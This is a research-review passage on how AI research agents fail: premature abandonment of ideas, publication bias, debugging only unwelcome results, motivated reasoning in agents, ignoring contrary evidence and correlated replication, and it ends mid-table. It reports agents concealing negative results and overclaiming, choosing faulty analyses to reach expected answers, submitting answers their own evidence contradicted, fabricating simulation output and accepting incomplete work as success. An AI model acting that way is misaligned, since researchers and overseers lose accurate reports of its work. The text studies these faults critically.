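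### What a list of dead ends should record

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes teams of agents that run machine-learning experiments and keep a shared "dead-end registry". Each entry lists a rejected direction, the change in performance and the reason for the rejection. An agent may not propose a setting within a rejected range unless it explains what is different.

The system guards against chance gains more carefully than against chance losses. The agent reruns a change that improves the score by less than two standard deviations of the noise, but it discards a change after one run if the score does not improve. In one test, agents tried to improve a program that trains a small language model. They accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, with an average gain of about 0.0007 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error), which is also the standard deviation between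 repeated runs. If the current best program's score were exact, a change that really helped by that much would show no gain in about 16% of single runs, and the agents would discard it. Rerunning every rejected change would have taken at most 86 more five-minute runs, or about seven hours on one processor.

In the same test, a single agent with the same list of dead ends accepted no changes in 100 experiments. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. A list of failures helps an agent avoid repeating them, but the agent still needs another source of new ideas.

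An experiment can fail because the idea is bad, the code is faulty or the budget was too small. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Agon* that their research system tends to abandon an idea after one negative experiment, although a subtle bug is the more likely cause of a failed first attempt. The system also invents explanations for failures. In one project, a search program had its reward reversed, so it explored the worst option at every step. The system attributed the poor results to a normal feature of the search method and never inspected the rewards. The researchers observed these errors while using the system and give no count of how often they occur.

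*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) proposes a more detailed record. A separate agent reads the code and output of a failed attempt and classifies the failure as a problem with the implementation, method, measurement or hypothesis. It also notes whether the failure is local, limited to certain conditions or general, and recommends whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route. The next agent must accept or reject each record and give its reasons. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates evidence about the research question from faults in the research process, such as missing files, and these faults should lead to repairs.

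One of Wang's examples shows why the cause of a failure matters. An agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's, and three versions of a neural network ran out of time on an ordinary processor. The record identified computing time as the shared cause and recommended linear regression, which passed. A note that neural networks don't work for this task would have been unsupported, because none had finished. An agent with a faster processor could still reasonably try them.

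On 38 scientific programming tasks, agents with one record of three failed rounds passed 47.4%, compared with 44.7% for agents that saw the raw output of their earlier attempts, a difference of one task. On three problems about waves, agents with records of earlier failures solved all three and agents without any records solved none. These tests are small, and they measure whether the records help the next attempt, not how often the records lead agents to rule out something that would have worked. One could test that by adding workable approaches to the records as failures and seeing whether agents ever retry them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds a similar gap in EvoScientist and another system, DeepScientist, neither of which has a test of how well it recovers when a finding it has promoted turns out to be wrong.

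Agents also make the opposite mistake of persisting with a failing approach. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents' own reviews were repeatedly negative, yet neither agent dropped its approach and started again. After one agent's early attempts to build a detector failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It had stayed with a failing project and drawn too broad a conclusion from the failure, though the study's design required it to produce a paper. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a paper on the multi-agent research system Station, says that some agents switch direction after a few failures they don't understand, while others get stuck on one kind of method. Station has each agent review its recent experiments and write its own policy for when to switch. Simply telling agents to persist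 could make them more likely to get stuck.

### Bias before the first experiment

An agent's expectations affect how it interprets a failure, and those expectations come partly from published papers. Journals rarely publish null results, in which a study does not find the effect it tested for. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles. Among the articles that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% highlighted statistically significant ones.

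Suppose an agent concludes from such papers that good directions succeed in 95% of attempts, when the true figure is 60%. In the earlier example, it would then cut the odds that a direction is good to a sixteenth of their previous value after one failure, instead of to half. It would give up too early even if it reasoned correctly from that belief. Some evidence suggests that records of failure can help. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on unpublished failed experiments predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did.

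Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure the distortion with a "null result gap":

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{presented as successful}\mid\text{published}) - \Pr(\text{true or replicable}\mid\text{published}).$$

Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful, and takes a replication rate of 36% from a project that repeated 100 studies. The gap between the two rates is 0.56. The estimated gap is 0.60 for drug discovery, based partly on a project that reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies, and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan describes all three estimates as rough, and chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented.

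The gap measures how far published claims overstate their reliability. Despite its name, it doesn't count missing null results. If journals published only true positive findings, the gap would be zero, but an agent that read them would learn nothing about what fails.

Chauhan also argues that research agents amplify the gap as they retrieve papers, summarise them and judge the resulting ideas. Chauhan multiplies factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for the three stages to get 2.18. Related studies suggested the direction of each bias, but Chauhan chose the factors rather than measuring them. The model also requires each factor to be at least 1, so it can never show a reduction. Amplification is therefore plausible, but the argument doesn't establish its size. Agents may also add to the problem with their own reports. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found overclaiming with concealed negative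 results in 78.1% of its analyses of agents' work.

Training may also narrow the range of ideas that agents propose. After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that this pulls scientific ideas towards consensus, because raters favour what is familiar. They asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64 in materials science, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and using ten different models raised this to only 3.6.

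So consulting several models adds little variety. It's less clear that preference training is the cause. Bisht and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with it, and the similarity could also arise because the models were trained on much of the same literature and were responding to the same papers. A better test would compare each model before and after preference training. Adding a reviewer does not restore the missing ideas, because it can only choose among those already produced. It may even remove the unusual ones, since Sun and colleagues report that their automated reviewers undervalue ideas with a small chance of a large payoff.

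### Disagreement that lasts long enough

A research community can keep pursuing a good direction after many of its members have given up on it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this possibility in computer models published in 2007 and 2010. In each round, simulated scientists use whichever method looks better to them and share the results with colleagues. If everyone sees every result, one run of misleading results can turn the whole community against the better method, and then nobody tests it. If each scientist sees only a few colleagues' results, misleading results spread more slowly, and someone is more likely to still be using the better method when its results improve. The community takes longer to agree but more often agrees on the better method.

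Strong initial opinions have the same effect, but strong opinions and sparse communication together can keep a community divided for too long. Zollman therefore recommends *transient* diversity, which lasts long enough for the evidence to accumulate and then ends. One of his examples is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers lost interest in it after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs. The study had missed the bacteria because it used a stain that shows them poorly, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s.

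The same logic applies to research agents. If five agents each test a good direction once and rely only on their own result, the chance that all five drop it is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. If all five follow the first agent's result, the chance is 40%.

The main objection is that Zollman's result is fragile. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings and found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, such as when there are few scientists, few tests per round and little difference between the methods. Otherwise it mostly slows the community down, so they consider it poor advice for real science. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja also found that the result depends on the model's assumptions.

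The little evidence from agents favours sharing results. When Gao and colleagues prevented their agents from seeing one another's results, performance fell on all four tasks, although these were mostly single runs. Zollman's model also assumes that the scientists' bad luck is independent, whereas five copies of one language model may write the same bug even if they are kept apart.

### Exploration bonuses and retests

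An individual agent can guard against giving up too early with an exploration bonus, like the one Anti-Persistence gives to options with few past results. AutoScientists gives a bonus to any direction with fewer than three experiments. This helps keep the agent from dropping a direction after one unlucky result, but not after three failures caused by the same bug.

For a rejected direction to return, its bonus has to keep growing while the agent works on other things. UCB1, a standard rule for bandit problems, has this property. It picks the option with the highest value of

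$$\text{average result}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the total number of attempts and $n$ is the number spent on that option. Suppose an agent has an established method that works half the time and one alternative that always fails. It will have tried the alternative about 36 times by its thousandth attempt. This is affordable with a single alternative but not with a hundred. Denrell and March note the same trade-off for any protection of this kind, since a learner that is slower to reject options will also persist longer with bad ones.

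Occasionally retesting old dead ends can take less work. Suppose one direction in ten is good and the agent has dropped each one after its first failure. About 5% of the dropped directions are good. Retesting one at random has a 3.2% chance of reviving a good direction, so the agent needs about 32 retests for each one it recovers. Worthless directions will also appear to succeed in 19% of their retests, so six out of seven apparent revivals are false, and the agent needs further tests to rule them out.

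An agent can do much better by retesting failed directions when something relevant has changed. After it fixes a bug, it can rerun the directions that failed while the bug was present, and when it gets a larger budget, it can return to those that ran out of time. It can do this only if it has recorded why each attempt failed.

The retest must also distinguish a good direction from a bad one. Harrison and colleagues give the example of a seller who is unsure which of two demand curves is correct. Under both curves, half the customers buy at a price of 1, so sales at that price don't help the seller identify the correct curve. A seller who always charges what currently looks most profitable can drift towards that price and stop learning. Modified policies that avoid uninformative prices keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. Similarly, if a small model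 would fail whether or not an idea is sound, retesting the idea on that model will produce another failure without showing whether the idea is sound.

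## Ignoring evidence and checking only unwelcome results

Retesting an abandoned idea helps only if the agent learns from the result. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a new data-cleaning step improves its predictions. It could ignore a test that shows no improvement. It could avoid evidence against its belief by running only tests that the step would pass whether or not it works. Or it could test the step fairly but look for bugs only when the result is disappointing, which is called asymmetric scrutiny. This third failure is the hardest to notice, because debugging is good practice and the bugs it finds are real.

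### Debugging only the disappointing results

Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments on an effect that does not exist. Ten have bugs that raise the measured effect by 10 points, ten have bugs that lower it by 10 points, and the other eighty have no bugs. Each result also has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average the agent will measure no effect, because the bugs cancel out.

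Now suppose the agent debugs every experiment with a negative result. It checks about 50 experiments and fixes the ten whose bugs lowered the effect. The ten results that bugs inflated look like successes, so it leaves them alone. Fixing only this half of the bugs raises the average result to 1 point, about 2.8 standard errors above zero, so an effect that was not statistically significant before the debugging now is.

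| What the agent checks | Experiments checked | Inflating bugs left | Deflating bugs left | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Every negative result | About 50 | 10 | 0 | +1 |
| A random half | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The ten highest and ten lowest results | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking a random half takes the same effort and finds as many bugs on average, but it doesn't favour either direction. Checking the extremes takes even less effort, but it works here only because the bugs are much larger than the random error.

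Checking only unwelcome results does more harm if the agent also learns from its results. The ten best results all come from faulty experiments, and an agent looking for lessons would probably start with those. Selective checking also raises the agent's recorded average, so an agent that keeps whatever raises its scores will keep doing it.

### Measuring the electron after Millikan

The classic example of asymmetric scrutiny comes from physics. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a precise value for the charge of the electron, based on the motion of charged oil drops in air. It was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a Caltech commencement address, Feynman (1974) said that each new measurement came out a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. His explanation was that physicists who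 got a number far above Millikan's searched for a mistake, while those who got a number close to his "didn't look so hard".

The published values do not show such a steady climb. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the ones its author could find. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 and the modern one is 1.602. The list has nothing between 1917 and 1928, and the American Physical Society quotes the historian Gerald Holton as saying that other experiments did not improve on Millikan's result for a decade. Physicists then began to use X-rays, and the values rose from 1.592 in 1928 to 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, slightly above the modern value. DavePhD, a contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes a 1935 review that describes two competing values about 0.7% apart, one from oil drops and one from X-rays.

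There are some hints that physicists deferred to Millikan. The 1928 X-ray value matches his almost exactly, and the 1935 review reports that in 1929 physicists generally trusted his value to one part in a thousand. Feynman's explanation is plausible, but these figures don't prove it, because a list of published values can't show which results physicists rechecked or left unpublished.

Writers also disagree about how Millikan selected his data. Jeng (2006), in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, reports that Millikan discarded a few drops because their charges were too far from what he expected, while claiming in print to have included them all. According to Linda Hall Library's *Robert Millikan*, later historians have largely vindicated him because the measurements he left out were uncertain. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) puts his estimate about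 14 standard errors below the true value and attributes the gap partly to the selection. With the larger uncertainty in SciPython's list, the gap is a little over three standard errors. Selecting drops can make an estimate look too precise, but Millikan also used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. That error was systematic, so more drops would not have revealed it. The X-ray measurements revealed it because they do not depend on the viscosity of air.

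### Other cases from physics, and blind analysis

Some of Jeng's other cases are easier to trace. Ernest Nichols and Gordon Hull made the first precise measurement of the pressure of light and reported that it agreed with theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found several mistakes in their calculations, including logarithms to the wrong base, and the corrected result differed from theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if the mistakes had worsened the agreement instead of improving it.

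In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron called the g-factor. They expected a value of 1 and obtained 1.02 ± 0.10, but the true value is about 2. The physicist Samuel Barnett had measured 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Peter Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the systematic errors that raised their result and left the ones that lowered it.

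These explanations rest on guesses about what the physicists were thinking. Jeng also cites a 1978 review that measured the direction of errors by comparing what human observers wrote down in 21 psychology studies with mechanical recordings of the same responses. About two-thirds of the observers' errors favoured their hypothesis, whereas unbiased observers would have erred equally in both directions. Patterns in published measurements are harder to interpret. *Not Normal* (2016) finds that physics measurements agree more closely when their publication dates are close together, but either shared methods or shared expectations could explain this.

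Physicists' main remedy is blind analysis, in which they finish their calculations before they can see whether the result is welcome. William Fairbank's group, searching for free quarks, measured charges on small metal spheres and got values close to −1/3, 0 and +1/3 of the electron's charge, as quark theory predicts. The group then added a secret random number to the raw data, repeated the calculation and subtracted the number only at the end. This time the charges were 0.19 and 0.25, which fitted no major theory. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* explains that physicists have to prevent experimenter's bias because they can't estimate its size the way they can with most systematic errors.

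A research agent could work the same way. A separate program could add a hidden number to its scores, or hide which method produced which score, until the agent has finished debugging. The agent would still miss some bugs, but it could no longer decide where to look for them based on which results it liked. The protection fails if the agent can read the hidden number or recognise the methods from their output.

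### Identical data under different labels

Agents seem to check unwelcome results more closely. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents the same data under different labels, in 1,800 runs across three subjects. In the medical task, the agents used 20,000 invented health records to judge whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Each run labelled the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X". All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

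In one version of the data, the exposure really caused cancer. An agent could find this by adjusting for patients' characteristics before the exposure. If it also adjusted for later doctor's visits and medication, it removed part of the effect it was supposed to measure, and the exposure looked less harmful. After fitting the correct model, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.1 further commands when the exposure was labelled alcohol and 4.5 when it was labelled vaccination. The other three agents also continued for longer with the vaccination label, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.6 Sol.

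An agent might have a good reason to analyse a vaccine differently from alcohol, so Yang made a second version in which the exposure was harmless and the faulty adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that thought vaccine studies need this adjustment would use it for vaccination in both versions. An agent looking for the answer it expected would use it for vaccination in the first version and for alcohol in the second. The table shows how often each agent chose the faulty analysis as its final answer.

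| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccination | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM showed the predicted reversal. Claude showed only half of it, since it never used the faulty analysis when the exposure was harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol never used the faulty analysis in either case, so the habit is not inevitable. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right.

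The agents were also right to doubt that a vaccine causes throat cancer. A reasonable sceptic could report the estimate from the correct analysis and explain why it might be misleading. Choosing a faulty analysis instead hides the doubt. Agents that reuse the result in a later project would then treat it as independent support for the original belief.

Clearer instructions helped. With the original instructions, GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccination runs on the same data. The vaccination figure rose to 28% when the task specified exactly which effect to estimate, and to 46% when it also specified that the visits and medication came after the exposure. But in open-ended research, often nobody knows the correct analysis well enough to write such instructions.

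### Choosing tests that a wrong guess will pass

An agent can also protect a belief by choosing tests that are unlikely to contradict it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by telling people that 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asking them to find it. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple that fits this guess also fits the rule. They can discover that the guess is wrong only by trying a triple that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3, and hearing "yes" again.

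*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a version of this game, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of three models separately. In each round the model stated its current guess and then proposed a triple. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B proposed about seven fitting triples for every one that broke its guess, and found the rule in 41% of games. When the researchers asked it to work out two rules at once, the hidden rule and its opposite, the ratio fell to about 1.3 to one and success rose to 60%.

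Two such prompts, the two-rule prompt and one that told the model to reverse one property of its last triple, raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. Models that answered without reasoning gained less, and the two-rule prompt lowered their average success from 19% to 13%.

A test's usefulness depends on whether rival explanations predict different results, so a test that fits the current guess can still be useful. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, which make such tests less useful. Reasoning also improved success for all three Qwen models without making them propose more triples that broke their guess, so better tests are only part of the explanation.

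*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that chooses its experiments on this basis. A small language model writes many candidate explanations, and the system looks for the experiment on which their predictions differ most. Once its confidence in one explanation passes a threshold, it switches to experiments that refine its details. This should work well if the correct explanation is among the candidates and the system does not become confident too soon. If it settles on a wrong explanation, it will refine that explanation instead of testing it against others.

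### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

A well-chosen test doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examined this problem in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains, with tasks ranging from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown compounds. In a sample of these runs, the agent left some evidence unused in 68% and revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in only 26%. In 71%, it never revised a hypothesis.

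In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra. It suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

The percentages depend on how a language model annotated 626 trajectories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested, labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and so on, then linked the steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgement it supported. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as evidence with no link to any later step.

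This method could overstate the problem in several ways:

- *One unused result is enough.* The 68% is the share of trajectories with at least one piece of unused evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignore. If an agent ignored 5% of its results at random, 64% of trajectories with 20 results would contain an ignored one.
- *Routine output counts as evidence.* The instructions required the labeller to mark every tool response as evidence, even a list of files. That may be why unused evidence appeared more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks built around testing hypotheses (60%).
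- *Missing links look like ignored evidence.* The instructions told the labeller to leave out any link it was unsure of. It also read at most 20 messages at a time, so it could miss links between distant steps.

Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 of the trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of them. They seem to have judged only the labels and links the model produced, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the links it missed. For example, in one published case, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file, but its later script used a file inside that folder, so it had apparently corrected the mistake without saying so. The researchers still list the mistake as a belief that the agent never revised.

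The figures are also uncertain because the paper's appendix contradicts itself. In its table, 81% of Claude's trajectories and 77% of GPT-4o's contain unused evidence, but the text beside it gives 88% for both. For revisions after contrary evidence, the table gives 41% for Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, while the text gives 4% and 1%. The examples leave little doubt that these agents sometimes disregard clear evidence, but the study doesn't establish how often.

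The researchers also conclude that improving the software around the model will not solve the problem. In their statistical analysis of task success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the surrounding program for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple programs, which differed mainly in how the model called its tools. Neither had a long-term memory, a separate planner or a critic. The labelled trajectories all came from one program, so they can't show whether the other changed how agents used evidence. A fairer conclusion is that the choice between these two programs had little effect on task success.

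The third model was GPT-OSS-120B, and all three are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents. Yang's results suggest that some newer models still treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently, while others mostly don't.

### Correct updating when the probabilities are known

Language models can revise their beliefs almost perfectly under the right conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested this with invented protein families. The model had to work out which of eight families a protein belonged to by choosing among six kinds of experiment. It was given the starting probability of each family and the exact statistical rules linking each family to the possible results, so the researchers could compare its beliefs after every experiment with the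 correct answer from Bayes' rule.

Without a reasoning mode, every model ended up giving the true family a probability over 30 percentage points below an ideal learner's. With reasoning, newer models' beliefs were nearly exact, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the ideal learner did. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes made up the output. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal learner.

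These results are compatible with those of Ríos-García and colleagues, partly because the models differ and partly because Filbry and colleagues supplied the possible explanations and the probability of each result under each one. A research agent usually has to work these out itself. Before it can apply Bayes' rule, it must notice that a result bears on its hypothesis, think of the alternatives and judge how likely the result would be under each of them.

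The isopropyl ester shows how an agent can go wrong before it reaches the calculation. Suppose it is 90% sure of its answer and knows that the spectra would certainly disagree if the answer were wrong. If it thinks that simulation errors would produce such a mismatch half the time even when the answer is right, its confidence should fall only to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times1}\approx 82\%.$$

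If such errors occur 1% of the time, it should fall to about 8%. Both calculations follow Bayes' rule. An agent can therefore keep almost any belief without making an arithmetic mistake if it exaggerates the chance of error whenever a result is unwelcome. The convergence theorems for Bayesian learners do not apply to such an agent, because they assume that the learner updates on what it observes without adjusting the probabilities to suit its preferred answer.

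Models can also contradict themselves when they can't see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 90% and above 95% with critics. When the questions were in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted one another in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma in one of 30. An agent that works over many sessions would therefore benefit from writing down its probabilities and its reasons for them. Before running an experiment, it could also record how likely each result would be under each explanation, which would make an unwelcome result harder to excuse.

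### Early errors and claims of success

A mistaken assumption early in a project can survive many later checks if those checks rely on the same assumption. If five independent checks each catch half of all errors, only about 3% of errors will get past all five. But if the error is in the project plan, and each check compares the work with that plan, all five may miss it.

Systems that run whole projects face this risk. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that designed and ran three psychology studies, with agents checking each stage's output before passing it on. The second and third studies reused the data the system had collected from 288 people for the first. A fault in how the system measured their memory or imagery could therefore have affected all three papers, even if every later analysis was correct. A checker would have to return to the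 original measurements to find such a fault.

Early errors do not always decide the outcome. Ríos-García and colleagues had agents continue from part of an earlier run. In procedural tasks, continuing from a failed run barely changed the agents' success rate, so they could often recover. Continuing from the first steps of a successful run helped with these tasks, but in tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. This fits the idea that a wrong hypothesis is harder to notice than some other mistakes because it may not produce an error message.

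An agent can raise the right objection and still fail to act on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro that reported a hypothesis as refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated. The agent considered it plausible that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea for three irrelevant reasons, even though an earlier version of its data, with stronger signals, had allowed 100% accuracy. The agent was defending a negative result, so checking only low scores or failed hypotheses more carefully would not have been the right remedy.

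Other agents accept work that falls short of the task. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents open research problems with detailed instructions, substantial computing power, no time limit and up to five retries. All 105 submissions were incomplete or fell short of the standard a scientist had set. The researchers read 64 of the trajectories and found that agents often treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Some ran fewer experiments than required or made an easier comparison. Others recognised that they had missed an objective but listed it as a limitation instead of trying another method. A reader of the final report would at least learn about that shortfall, but an agent that stored the project as a success might start its next project without the warning.

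## Independent replication

An agent has difficulty finding its own systematic errors because its checks tend to rest on the same assumptions as its results. Another agent or a person can repeat the work, but a repeat with the same likely sources of error will usually confirm a false result and make it look better supported. Replication therefore helps only if it is independent, meaning that it uses a process that does not share the original study's likely sources of error.

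### Four ways to repeat a study

| Type of repeat | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code on the original data | Misreported numbers, missing files, unrecorded manual steps | Bugs, faulty data, a flawed method |
| Rewrite the code from the description | Bugs, choices missing from the description | Faulty data, flaws in the method as described |
| Collect new data and use the same method | Lucky results, faults in the first dataset | Flaws in the method, and bugs if the code is the same |
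| Test the claim by another method | Flaws in the first method or instrument | Assumptions that both methods share |

The agent that dropped incomplete records from its test data would get the same false gain if it reran the code, rewrote it from an accurate description, or collected new data and cleaned them the same way. Testing a claim by another method can catch errors that persist through such repetition, as when X-ray measurements corrected Millikan's value for the electron's charge.

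Rewriting a program from its published description can expose errors that rerunning it would repeat. In a well-known 2016 simulation, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled competing labs in which those that publish most pass on their methods. Because of a bug, each lab chose between repeating an old study and testing a new idea using the replication rate all labs had started with instead of its own. Rerunning the program would have reproduced the published graph. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version whose programmer worked from the paper's text before looking at the old code. In this version, the labs' replication rate rose to nearly 100% and then fell, which the original had missed. The other four figures matched, and the results still supported the main conclusion that rewarding publication lowers the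 quality of research. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the bug in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023). Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it.

Rerunning an analysis can confirm its numbers without checking how they were interpreted. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question, studied it with public data and wrote a paper. A reviewer from another model family, Claude Opus 5.5, then reran the analysis and examined the records. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five studies, and its most important objections concerned what the numbers meant. One draft claimed that certain features of satellite images helped to match wetlands with similar water levels through the year. But shuffled features had changed the results as much as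 the real ones, and the draft's abstract did not follow a rule the agent had written for this case. The reviewer caught this by also comparing the claims with the plans and the control results, and the agent then reported that it had not established a benefit.

When two labs build everything separately, their results can differ by far more than chance would explain. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a population of some ten thousand agents organised into labs. One lab reported that a language model trained better when grown from a smaller trained model than when started from scratch. Another lab rebuilt the training pipeline, including the training text, and found an advantage more than twice as large. Its three runs from scratch varied nearly a hundred times less than the advantage it measured, so repeating its own runs would only have made the lab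 more certain of its figure. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree. The rebuild showed that the size of the effect depends on details of the set-up, but it did not show which figure is right.

### What a second success is worth

Suppose that 10% of the claims an agent tests are true, and that its experiments support 80% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 80 true ones and 45 false ones will then pass, so a claim that passes has a 64% chance of being true. If a second agent retests these 125 claims with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first agent's, 64 true claims and about 2 false ones will pass again, so a claim that passes both tests is about 97% likely to be true.

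Now suppose there is a chance $c$ that whatever produced a false positive also misleads the replicator, for instance because both agents misread the same variable. A false claim then passes the replication with probability $c + (1-c)\times 0.05$, and the chance that a twice-successful claim is true becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8^2}{0.1\times0.8^2+0.9\times0.05\times[\,c+(1-c)\times0.05\,]}.$$

| Chance of repeating the cause | Claim true after a success | Claim true after a failure |
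|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 27% |
| 10% | 91% | 29% |
| 20% | 86% | 32% |
| 50% | 73% | 43% |

If a replication has a 50% chance of repeating whatever caused a false result, its success raises confidence in the claim only from 64% to 73%. An agent that treated the replication as independent would raise its confidence to 97%. A failed replication is also weaker evidence against the claim, because false claims fail less often when the cause of the error can be repeated.

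Correlation also limits what an agent can gain from many checks. If $n$ checks have equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent checks. Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8, and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many checks the agent adds, the effective number stays below $1/\rho$, which here is 2.

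### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A natural way to seek independence is to give the replication to a different language model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how different models' mistakes really are. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond that level:

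$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.)

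Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges still favored similar models after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. These models are now old, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

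Three newer studies measured the loss. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of 568 events.

| Study | Judges or forecasters | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
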